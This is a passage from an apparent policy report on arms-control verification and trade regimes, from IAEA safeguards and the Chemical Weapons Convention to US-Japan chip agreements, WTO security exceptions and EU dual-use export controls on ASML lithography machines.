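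The protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had brought one into force by June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Even with a protocol, establishing that a country has nothing hidden takes years. The EU noted in June 2026 that the agency, in its report for 2025, had concluded for only 75 states that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use, and that it was still evaluating another 63. For most other states, the agency can vouch only for the material they have declared.

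The IAEA has also moved away from treating every country's plants alike. Its staff now map the routes by which a particular state could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material and estimate how long each would take. Inspectors focus most on routes that would take two years or less and those involving the most sensitive material. This has left the number of visits unchanged or reduced it for almost all states.

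### Tying exports to inspection

The NPT required exporters to demand safeguards but did not list the equipment this covered. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975.

The group's first control list is called a trigger list because a request for anything on it triggers conditions. Before approving a sale, the exporting government obtains the buyer's formal assurances that it will use the item peacefully, accept IAEA safeguards, guard the material and not pass it on without consent. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the members added a list of dual-use items. They also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, rather than just on what they import, with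 an exception for the five nuclear-weapon states.

SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed new items at the NSG, as it has at Wassenaar. China has been a member of the NSG since 2004 but is not a member of Wassenaar. The larger difference is that an NSG member can rely on IAEA inspectors after a sale. They have a legal right to visit the buyer's declared nuclear plants for as long as the buyer's safeguards agreement lasts. A Wassenaar member that licenses a machine has to rely on its own officials and the buyer's word.

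The network run by A. Q. Khan evaded export controls and inspections. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His associates ordered parts from several countries, shipped them through Dubai and had a factory in Malaysia make thousands more. Many of the parts could pass for ordinary precision-engineered components, and neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

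Intelligence agencies, rather than the IAEA, uncovered the network. In October 2003 American and British officials arranged to stop the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Within three months the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls, whether or not it belongs to a suppliers' club.

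The NSG weakened its rule in 2008 by exempting India. The United States wanted to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. In return for the exemption, India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants, place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Several smaller members resisted, but on 6 September the group approved the exemption by consensus.

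Supporters could point out that more Indian reactors were under inspection than before. Critics answered that India had gained the main commercial benefit of the treaty without giving up its weapons, and that imported fuel would free its own uranium for bombs. The exemption also made it harder to refuse others. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty, and said that an earlier contract covered them. India has since sought NSG membership, but China has blocked it. The episode suggests that the strength of a supply condition depends on how willing the largest supplier is to lose a valuable customer or ally over it.

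### When a state stops cooperating

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it judges that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it a day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it needed only one more day's notice to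 complete its withdrawal. It tested a bomb in 2006.

Detection worked in this case, but enforcement failed because the Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test. The members have also not amended the treaty to prevent withdrawal. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA board, so a few governments can block it.

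Iran has stayed in the treaty but kept inspectors away from most of its nuclear sites. It stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA board found that Iran's failure to explain undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

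Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, and it had verified all but 8 kg of this, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That much uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and the agency aims to check such material every month. In June 2026, the agency could not give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It could only watch vehicles near a tunnel entrance on commercial satellite images.

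Iran did allow some inspections at undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, under an agreement reached with the IAEA in Cairo. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, in Arms Control Today, recounts that 19 of the board's 35 members voted in November for a resolution demanding full access, and that Iran then cancelled the agreement. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that by November the agency's only inspections of the past quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant.

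Iran says that monitoring cannot resume under threat of attack and that others must not misuse information about its programme (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The IAEA replies that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement. The agency has the better legal case, but any inspectorate has to answer Iran's concern about misuse of information, because a state that declares where it keeps valuable equipment gives its enemies a list of targets if the information leaks.

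### A treaty written for an industry

Thousands of companies handle chemicals that could go into a weapon, while few handle plutonium. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ink solvent that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons for all members equally and regulates the ingredients according to how dangerous and how commercially useful they are. Its 193 members include every large chemical producer. Egypt and North Korea have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

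The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules and also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals. The thresholds below are yearly amounts at one plant.

| Category | Examples | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost any production | All declared facilities | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, by chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes, by chemical | Banned since 2000 |
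| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Only with an end-use certificate |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | No limit |

Each year companies report their production to a national authority, which sends the figures to the OPCW. The OPCW then selects plants to visit, giving at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 plant, where the inspection lasts no more than a day. Inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

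The industry worried most about trade secrets, and the convention lets a company cover equipment or documents that are unrelated to the inspection. When inspectors analyse samples on site, they can set their instruments to identify only chemicals relevant to the treaty. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, while nearly 5,000 plants were subject to inspection. Inspectors would therefore visit a typical plant about once every twenty years, although they visited the riskier ones much more often.

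The convention has a stronger tool for suspected cheating, the challenge inspection, which any member can demand anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has ever requested one. Governments may fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state, or that the accused would demand one in return.

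The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members gave companies a reason to want their governments to join. When the US Senate was debating ratification in 1997, American chemical manufacturers lobbied in favour and warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in lost sales. Most industries would resist foreign inspectors, but the manufacturers considered losing customers worse. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

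The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that its members had declared. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Members can also update the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals. After Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the members, including Russia, agreed to add that family of chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020.

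### Syria

Syria had not joined the convention when rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with the United States on a plan to remove the weapons, and Syria joined the convention within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous at sea.

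Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Syrian forces kept using chlorine, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack, and that November Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to extend the team's mandate.

Russia, however, has no veto at the OPCW. The organisation's members can decide by a two-thirds majority, and in June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its investigators attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. These measures did little to hurt Bashar al-Assad's government, but majority voting let the OPCW keep gathering evidence when a body that required consensus would have stopped. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors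 back, and the OPCW estimated that there might be more than 100 sites to examine.

### What it took to build them

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because American alliances protected countries such as West Germany and Japan without their needing a bomb, and many other countries never wanted one. But safeguards made restraint easier, since a government could see that its neighbours were also under inspection.

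Both treaties followed agreement between rivals, and neither required the strongest states to give up something they still thought essential. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together because neither wanted more nuclear powers, and Moscow particularly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. The treaty let both keep their own arsenals. By the time governments finished negotiating the chemical convention, the two had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which their armed forces no longer valued highly.

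Physics also made nuclear inspection easier. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. Chemical inspectors had no such advantage, so negotiators spent years on thresholds and confidentiality rules, and governments tested them in trial inspections at working factories.

These inspection systems took many years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953 and the IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty that sent its inspectors into most countries did not take effect until 1970. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997. Negotiators in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 and finished the treaty text in 1992, and the treaty entered into force in 1997.

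Crises sped up particular steps. India's nuclear test led to the creation of the NSG within about a year, and the Ghouta attack led Syria to join the chemical convention in less than two months. The OPCW's first team reached Damascus on 1 October 2013, less than six weeks after the attack. It could move that fast because the OPCW had been training inspectors for 16 years.

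## Trade agreements on semiconductors since 1986

Governments have negotiated over the chip trade since the 1980s, mostly about prices, tariffs and subsidies. A 1986 agreement between the US and Japan set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips and a target for foreign companies' chip sales in Japan. A decade later, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) began to abolish tariffs on chips and chipmaking machines. Chip companies have their own forum, the World Semiconductor Council, which includes both mainland Chinese and Taiwanese firms. None of these arrangements limits export controls, which governments defend under the WTO's exception for national security.

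### The US–Japan agreement

Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the early 1980s. Demand for computers then slowed, and the price of a leading memory chip, the 256K DRAM, fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985. Most American makers left the market, leaving only Texas Instruments and Micron selling DRAM to other companies. The American industry accused its Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling abroad below the home price or the cost of production. In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, the economist Douglas Irwin gives reasons to doubt that imports caused the slump: Japanese firms were losing money too, and their share of the American DRAM market was falling.

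American trade law gave the US chip industry leverage over Japan. In December 1985 the US Commerce Department opened its own dumping case, and its preliminary findings implied duties averaging nearly 40 per cent on Japanese memory chips of 256K and above. Japan settled on 30 July 1986, just before the deadline, and the two governments signed the agreement on 2 September.

Under the agreement, the Commerce Department used each Japanese company's costs to calculate a minimum price for its chips every quarter, and the company promised not to sell them in the United States for less. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) agreed to monitor prices in other countries as well. American chipmakers had insisted on this because Japanese firms could otherwise have moved their cheap chips there and undercut them.

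Japan also promised to urge its companies to buy more foreign chips. The published text, GATT's *Arrangement concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986), contains no target for these purchases, but in a secret letter Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"*, American negotiators wanted to match the 20 per cent share that Japanese firms held in the United States. The United States treated the letter as a promise, but Japan denied that it was one. Irwin points out that the secrecy helped Japan because the United States could not publish the text it accused Japan of breaking.

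### Raising prices through export licences

MITI had no legal power to set export prices, so it used the licences it already issued for COCOM, the Cold War export control club. From November 1986 its officials checked prices while they reviewed licence applications. In January 1987 they lowered the value at which a shipment needed a licence from one million yen to 50,000 yen. This almost doubled the number of applications, and some licences took months to issue. MITI also published quarterly demand forecasts and expected companies to match their production to these forecasts. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 per cent cut in output.

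The Commerce Department based its first minimum prices on old production data, and the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled by late September 1986. Chips remained cheaper in Asia, and Irwin repeats stories of traders who flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the border into the United States. A car boot supposedly held about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip.

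Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market rose only from 8.5 per cent just before the agreement to 9.0 per cent in early 1987. That April, President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools. He lifted some of them later in the year as Japanese export prices rose, but kept the rest because American sales in Japan were still too low.

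### The ruling against Japan

The European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade rules that preceded the WTO, because a deal to which it was not a party had raised the price its manufacturers paid for chips. GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the panel report on the case, records similar problems described by other buyers. Singapore said that the price of a DRAM had risen from $1.80 to at least $2.70, and that companies waited up to three months for deliveries that used to take four to six weeks.

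Article XI of GATT forbids governments to restrict exports except through duties, taxes or other charges. Japan argued that it had only made requests, which companies were free to ignore. The panel found that companies had enough reason to comply and that the scheme depended on government action. It therefore concluded that Japan was restricting exports to countries other than the United States. Delays of up to three months in issuing export licences also broke the rule. The panel did not find that Japan favoured American chips over European ones, partly because the United States was still punishing Japan for buying too few American chips.

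On this reasoning, a government can break world trade rules just by asking a chipmaker not to sell abroad. But the European Community had challenged only MITI's use of COCOM licences to check prices, not COCOM's controls themselves, so the panel did not rule on security controls.

Japan's ambassador disputed parts of the report but promised to comply if the GATT Council adopted it, according to SUNS (1988), a Geneva news service. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that Japan then began collecting export prices only after shipment. The European Community soon wanted its own price floors, and in 1989 agreed with Japan on minimum prices for chips sold in Europe.

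### Who gained from the price floor

A chip factory turns out fewer faulty chips as its staff gain experience, so its costs fall. Companies therefore often sell their early output below its current cost. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the agreement's price floor did not allow for this and harmed American industry more than Japanese. The floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, and Japanese firms had about 90 per cent of that business. It did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers also paid less for memory than their foreign competitors.

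South Korean producers benefited as well. Samsung had entered the DRAM business in 1983 and lost heavily in the slump. It was not bound by the agreement, so it could expand and sell at the higher prices while MITI held back Japanese output. By 1992 it was the world's largest DRAM maker. Samsung had also kept investing through the downturn, so the agreement's contribution is hard to isolate, but an agreement between the two largest producing countries clearly gave a third an opening. Governments that restrict chip exports today risk doing the same for any capable producer they leave out.

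American computer makers lobbied against the price floor, and the two governments dropped it when they renewed the agreement in 1991. The new text openly included the 20 per cent figure. Foreign firms' share passed 20 per cent in the last quarter of 1992. By then Japanese buyers were turning to personal computers, which used American processors, so they might have bought more foreign chips even without the agreement. The agreement expired in the summer of 1996.

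The 1986 semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan had no inspectors, but measuring market share hardly required them because both governments could read the sales statistics. The United States could also punish Japan by imposing tariffs on goods that Japanese companies badly wanted to sell in the American market.

### How the Information Technology Agreement removed tariffs

In December 1996, 29 governments meeting in Singapore adopted the Information Technology Agreement, a plurilateral deal (one among a limited group of states). They agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, telecommunications equipment, chips and many of the machines that make chips. The agreement would take effect only if governments representing about 90 per cent of world trade in these products had joined by 1 April 1997. The first 29 accounted for about 83 per cent, and enough others joined in time.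 Most participants cut their tariffs to zero in equal steps between July 1997 and January 2000.

The 90 per cent condition limited free riding. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a WTO member that lowers a tariff for one member must normally lower it for all. Brazil, which never joined the agreement, can therefore sell computers tariff-free to participants while keeping its own tariffs. Participants could accept this because the outsiders' markets were small.

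In December 2015 more than 50 WTO members agreed to abolish tariffs on another 201 products, which accounted for about $1.3 trillion in annual trade. The new list includes multi-component chips, which combine a chip with parts such as sensors, and more types of chipmaking equipment. Together, the two lists cover AI processors, memory, servers and lithography machines, but not refined gallium or germanium. China and Taiwan take part in both agreements. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", a status that does not require other members to recognise it as a state.

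Participants write the zero tariffs into their WTO commitments, so other members can bring a case against any government that breaks them. The United States, Japan and Taiwan brought such a case in 2008 over European Union duties on some flat screens, television set-top boxes and multifunction printers, and a panel ruled in their favour in 2010. Governments can still override these commitments for security reasons. The United States promised not to tax imported chips, but it now imposes a 25 per cent tariff on Nvidia's H200, citing national security.

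Governments could apply the tariff agreement's participation threshold to export controls, but they would have to define it differently. If one country keeps its tariffs, the others lose only some sales, but one country that keeps selling advanced lithography machines can defeat a control that all the others observe. A threshold of 90 per cent of trade would therefore be no use if the missing 10 per cent included another supplier of the same machine. A threshold that required every such supplier to join could reassure a government that it would not have to give up sales before its competitors did.

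### The World Semiconductor Council

The Japanese and American chip industries agreed to set up the World Semiconductor Council when the US–Japan agreement ended, according to JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association. The council first met in Hawaii in April 1997, and European and South Korean companies also took part. The Taiwanese and mainland Chinese industry associations joined later. Officials from the six regions meet separately each year, at the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS), to consider the council's recommendations.

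Taiwan takes part in both the World Semiconductor Council and the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS) as "Chinese Taipei", a name that Beijing tolerates. GAMS's *Chairman's Summary* (2014) records that delegations from China and Chinese Taipei attended the government meeting in Fukuoka. GAMS's *Chairman's Summary* (2015) lists a delegation from Chinese Taipei but none from China. At the council's thirtieth meeting, in Geneva on 11 June 2026, Cliff Hou of TSMC led the Taiwanese delegation, Li Wei of China Key System the mainland Chinese one, and Lisa Su of AMD the American one.

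The council has done best on technical matters where the companies share an interest. In 2005 the governments of the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan agreed to abolish tariffs on packages containing several chips. GAMS then discussed multi-component chips in 2014 and 2015, shortly before the expanded Information Technology Agreement removed tariffs on them. Companies have also cut their emissions of perfluorinated compounds, which are powerful greenhouse gases, under voluntary targets. The current target is a reduction rate of 85 per cent by 2030, up from 82.6 per cent in 2022.

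Agreement on subsidies has been harder to reach. In 2017 the governments adopted the council's guidelines, under which public support for chipmakers should be transparent, treat foreign firms equally and not distort trade. They then exchanged information on 42 support programmes, partly because governments were failing to report their subsidies fully to the WTO. A third round, on 12 more programmes, has stalled. In its June 2026 statement, the World Semiconductor Council (2026) noted that the governments disagreed about what counts as a support programme and had not confirmed that year's usual workshop on the subject. It asked them to decide whether to finish the round, start another or talk informally instead.

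The council also urged governments to restore a WTO ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions. The ban lapsed after ministers failed to renew it at a meeting in Cameroon in March 2026. Chip companies constantly send designs and manufacturing data across borders and fear that countries will start to tax these files.

The statement does not mention export controls, even though they determine which of the companies represented in Geneva may sell to which others. The closest it comes is to note that government policies have in some cases made supply chains more vulnerable. This omission has probably helped to keep Chinese, Taiwanese and American companies meeting with one another. The council can only make recommendations, and antitrust lawyers attend its meetings because competitors may not fix prices or divide up markets. Its members have little to gain from raising a dispute that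 their governments have not resolved, and GAMS cannot force any government to change its policy. The council plans to meet next in Shanghai in May 2027.

### The security exception

An export licence requirement aimed at China appears to break two GATT rules that are now part of WTO law. Article XI forbids most export restrictions, and Article I requires a member to treat all other members alike. In 2014 the United States, the EU and Japan won a case under Article XI against Chinese export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China had defended the quotas mainly as conservation measures, and it abolished them in 2015.

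Security controls have a much stronger defence in Article XXI, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each member judges for itself whether it meets these conditions, so a panel can only note that a member has invoked the article.

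WTO panels have held that they can review a member's claim that national security excuses it from WTO rules. In 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. It let Russia judge what its security required, provided that the measures had some plausible connection with the emergency. Russia won the case. In 2020, another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found that it did not justify Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. On 9 December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because the United States had not shown that there was a serious enough emergency.

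Three days later, China began its own case, DS615, by asking the United States for consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute, over the chip controls of October 2022. Its complaint covered trade in goods and also relied on WTO agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property, according to the US trade representative's (USTR) page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. China said that the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to Inquirer Business' *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (2022). A USTR spokesman replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, according to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. Taiwan asked to join the consultations in January 2023, pointing to its companies'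 26 per cent share of world chip revenue. In its answer, USTR repeated the American position on national security.

If a panel heard the case, the United States would have a better argument than it had for its steel tariffs. AI chips have military uses, which the United States cited in its rules of October 2022, so the controls might qualify as limits on goods that indirectly supply a military establishment. China could answer that most of the chips go to civilian companies and that the real aim is to hold back a commercial rival. The rulings on Russia, Saudi Arabia and steel all concerned the clause about emergencies, so they give little guidance on how far the military clause extends.

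USTR lists DS615, China's WTO complaint against US chip export controls, as pending, and no panel has ruled on it. China would gain little from winning, because the United States could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The United States appealed the rulings against its steel tariffs in this way in January 2023. China also has reason not to press for a narrow reading of Article XXI, the GATT's national security exception, since it may need that exception to defend its own controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths.

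## The European Union's export and chip laws

The European Union can make an export control on chips binding in 27 countries, which neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the WTO can do. Its Dual-Use Regulation contains a common list of items that need an export licence. National governments still decide which sales to allow, so the Dutch government controls where ASML may sell its lithography machines. Since November 2025 the common list has included chipmaking and quantum items that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list. A separate law, the Chips Act, deals with subsidies and shortages. The EU did not use the act's emergency powers in October 2025, when China stopped exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker.

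### A common list and national licences

The Dual-Use Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2021) is based on a treaty article that gives the EU power over trade policy. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and a licence for a sensitive machine involves both. The regulation therefore has the European Commission, the EU's executive, keep the common list up to date, while national authorities handle the licences.

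The common list has more than 1,800 items, according to WorldECR. A company exporting one of them from the EU applies to the authority in its home country, which can license a single sale, license a series of sales to several buyers or countries, or refuse. A licence from one member state is valid throughout the EU, so a Dutch company can ship a machine from a Belgian port. The Commission cannot reverse a national decision. In 2024 national authorities approved exports worth €77.6 billion, or 3 per cent of the EU's goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

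One rule limits how far member states can undercut each other. Before approving a sale, an authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical one and, if so, consult that state's government. It may still approve the sale but must then explain its reasons to the other member states and the Commission. A Wassenaar member, by contrast, sends a notice only after approving the sale.

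Article 9 of the regulation lets a government control items that are not on the common list, for reasons of public security or human rights. The government notifies the Commission, which publishes the national lists together, and Article 10 lets other member states use them. The Commission published the first such compilation in October 2023, according to ESU (2023), a research unit at the University of Liège. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the July 2026 edition, which contains lists from three countries. The Dutch list covers chipmaking equipment, the Spanish one covers chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, and the Finnish one covers high-performance chips such as graphics processors and TPUs.

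Under Article 10, a national list applies to exporters in other member states only if their own authorities notify them. For example, an Austrian company exporting AI chips that only Finland has listed needs a licence if the Austrian authorities tell it that the chips may be meant for a use that threatens public security or human rights. If the authorities do not know about the sale, or do not act, the company can export the chips without a licence.

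The Commission fears that exporters will exploit these differences. Most dual-use goods move between member states without a licence, so a trader could buy a listed item in one country and export it from another that does not control it. More than half of the member states have controls beyond the common list, and WorldECR reports that the Commission sees a risk of an "incoherent patchwork". In April 2025 the Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that governments coordinate their national lists before adopting them.

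### How the Netherlands licenses ASML

ASML's EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, and therefore on the EU's, when a Chinese customer ordered one. In 2019 the Dutch government let ASML's licence for that sale lapse, and the company has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

Most of the older deep ultraviolet machines needed no licence, so the Dutch government used Article 9 after its 2023 understanding with the United States and Japan. A ministerial order took effect on 1 September 2023 and required a licence for the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, which print through a film of water to get finer patterns. The order applies to every destination outside the EU and does not name China.

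ASML sends each application to a customs office that handles export licences for the Dutch foreign ministry. The ministry considers the machine, the buyer and the likely use, and can revoke a licence after granting it. ASML had a licence to ship two of its newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, to China in 2023, but the government partly revoked the licence shortly before the end of the year. As a result, a few Chinese customers did not receive machines they had expected.

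The United States thought the Dutch order was too narrow, so in October 2023 it extended its own controls to two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they were going to certain Chinese factories. ASML had to ask the US Commerce Department for permission until September 2024, when the Dutch government added both models to its national list and took over the licensing decisions. The Dutch government added more measuring and inspection equipment to the list in April 2025.

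These models differ mainly in how precisely they align one layer of a chip with the layer below. *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a Commission presentation, gives the definition now on the common list. It covers any lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. It also covers machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less and their alignment error is at most 1.5 nanometres. The NXT:1980i's alignment error is slightly above that limit, so the Netherlands still needs its national list to control it.

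The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would take much of this choice away from the Dutch government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, explains that the bill would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment.

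ASML earned 33 per cent of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Its finance chief estimates that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects that China would also punish the Netherlands for complying, to deter others from siding with the United States, although he notes that the White House could choose not to enforce the toughest provisions.

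At a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch government's opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has an industrial interest too, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had "no leakage".

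The claim about leakage is too strong for EU controls in general, since Ukraine keeps finding parts from EU countries in Russian weapons. It is more plausible for ASML, because those parts are mostly small components that pass through several traders, whereas a lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to install it. Šefčovič's larger difficulty is that he has little to offer the United States in return, because although he can negotiate on trade for all 27 countries, only the Dutch government can refuse ASML a licence.

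### Adding what Russia had blocked

The Commission could not simply add ASML's newer immersion machines to the EU's common control list. It says the EU has no power to set uniform export controls independently of the international regimes, except on surveillance technology. Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission amend the list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the regimes. Until 2025, this meant copying what Wassenaar and the other regimes had formally adopted, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar also kept an item off the EU's list.

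The Commission proposed a broader reading of Article 17 in a white paper of January 2024. Under this reading, a commitment might count if the member states had accepted it, even if the Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted it. Ministers supported the aim. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) quotes Valdis Dombrovskis, then trade commissioner, welcoming their promise to work on putting the blocked controls into EU law.

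According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission consulted national experts in June and adopted the new list on 8 September. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, did not object within the two months allowed, and the list became law in every member state on 15 November.

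The new entries are numbered in the 500s, which distinguishes them from entries the clubs have agreed. The lithography entry, for example, is 3B501. ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* lists the other chipmaking additions, including etching machines, equipment that deposits material one atomic layer at a time, and the masks that carry a circuit's pattern in an EUV machine. The Commission also added quantum computers, the cooling systems they need and some advanced programmable chips.

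The legal basis for the new list is open to doubt, although nobody with the power to stop it tried to. The law firm Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) explains that the Commission treated the controls as Wassenaar commitments even though the Arrangement had not put them on its lists. A company that lost a sale could argue that a state cannot accept a commitment as a Wassenaar member if the Arrangement has rejected it. That argument is harder to dismiss because Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar. The Commission's best answer is that the regulation refers to commitments accepted by states rather than decisions taken by bodies such as Wassenaar, and that all 27 governments agreed.

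SIPRI worries that export controls aimed at one rival lack legitimacy. This concern applies less to the EU's control-list entries than to American ones, because the EU's cover all destinations. They still mainly affect China, which buys far more of the listed chipmaking equipment than any other country to which member states are likely to refuse exports.

The Commission used the same method again for a second update, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288. It took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a customs software maker. The update adds machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, more EUV equipment and machines that clean wafers one at a time. It also extends the entry on integrated circuits, which the Brussels Times reports now includes some chips with "one or more digital processing units", a phrase that also appears in the American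 entry for AI chips. The update therefore probably puts some AI chips on the common list, four years after the United States first controlled them and some months after Finland's national list appeared in the compilation.

This procedure avoids the Russian veto but may give each EU government a veto. The Council can block a finished update only by a qualified majority, in this case at least 20 of the 27 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. But the Commission's legal argument depends on commitments that all the member states have accepted. If Hungary, for example, had declined those commitments in May 2025, the Commission would have had a much weaker case for making the controls binding there.

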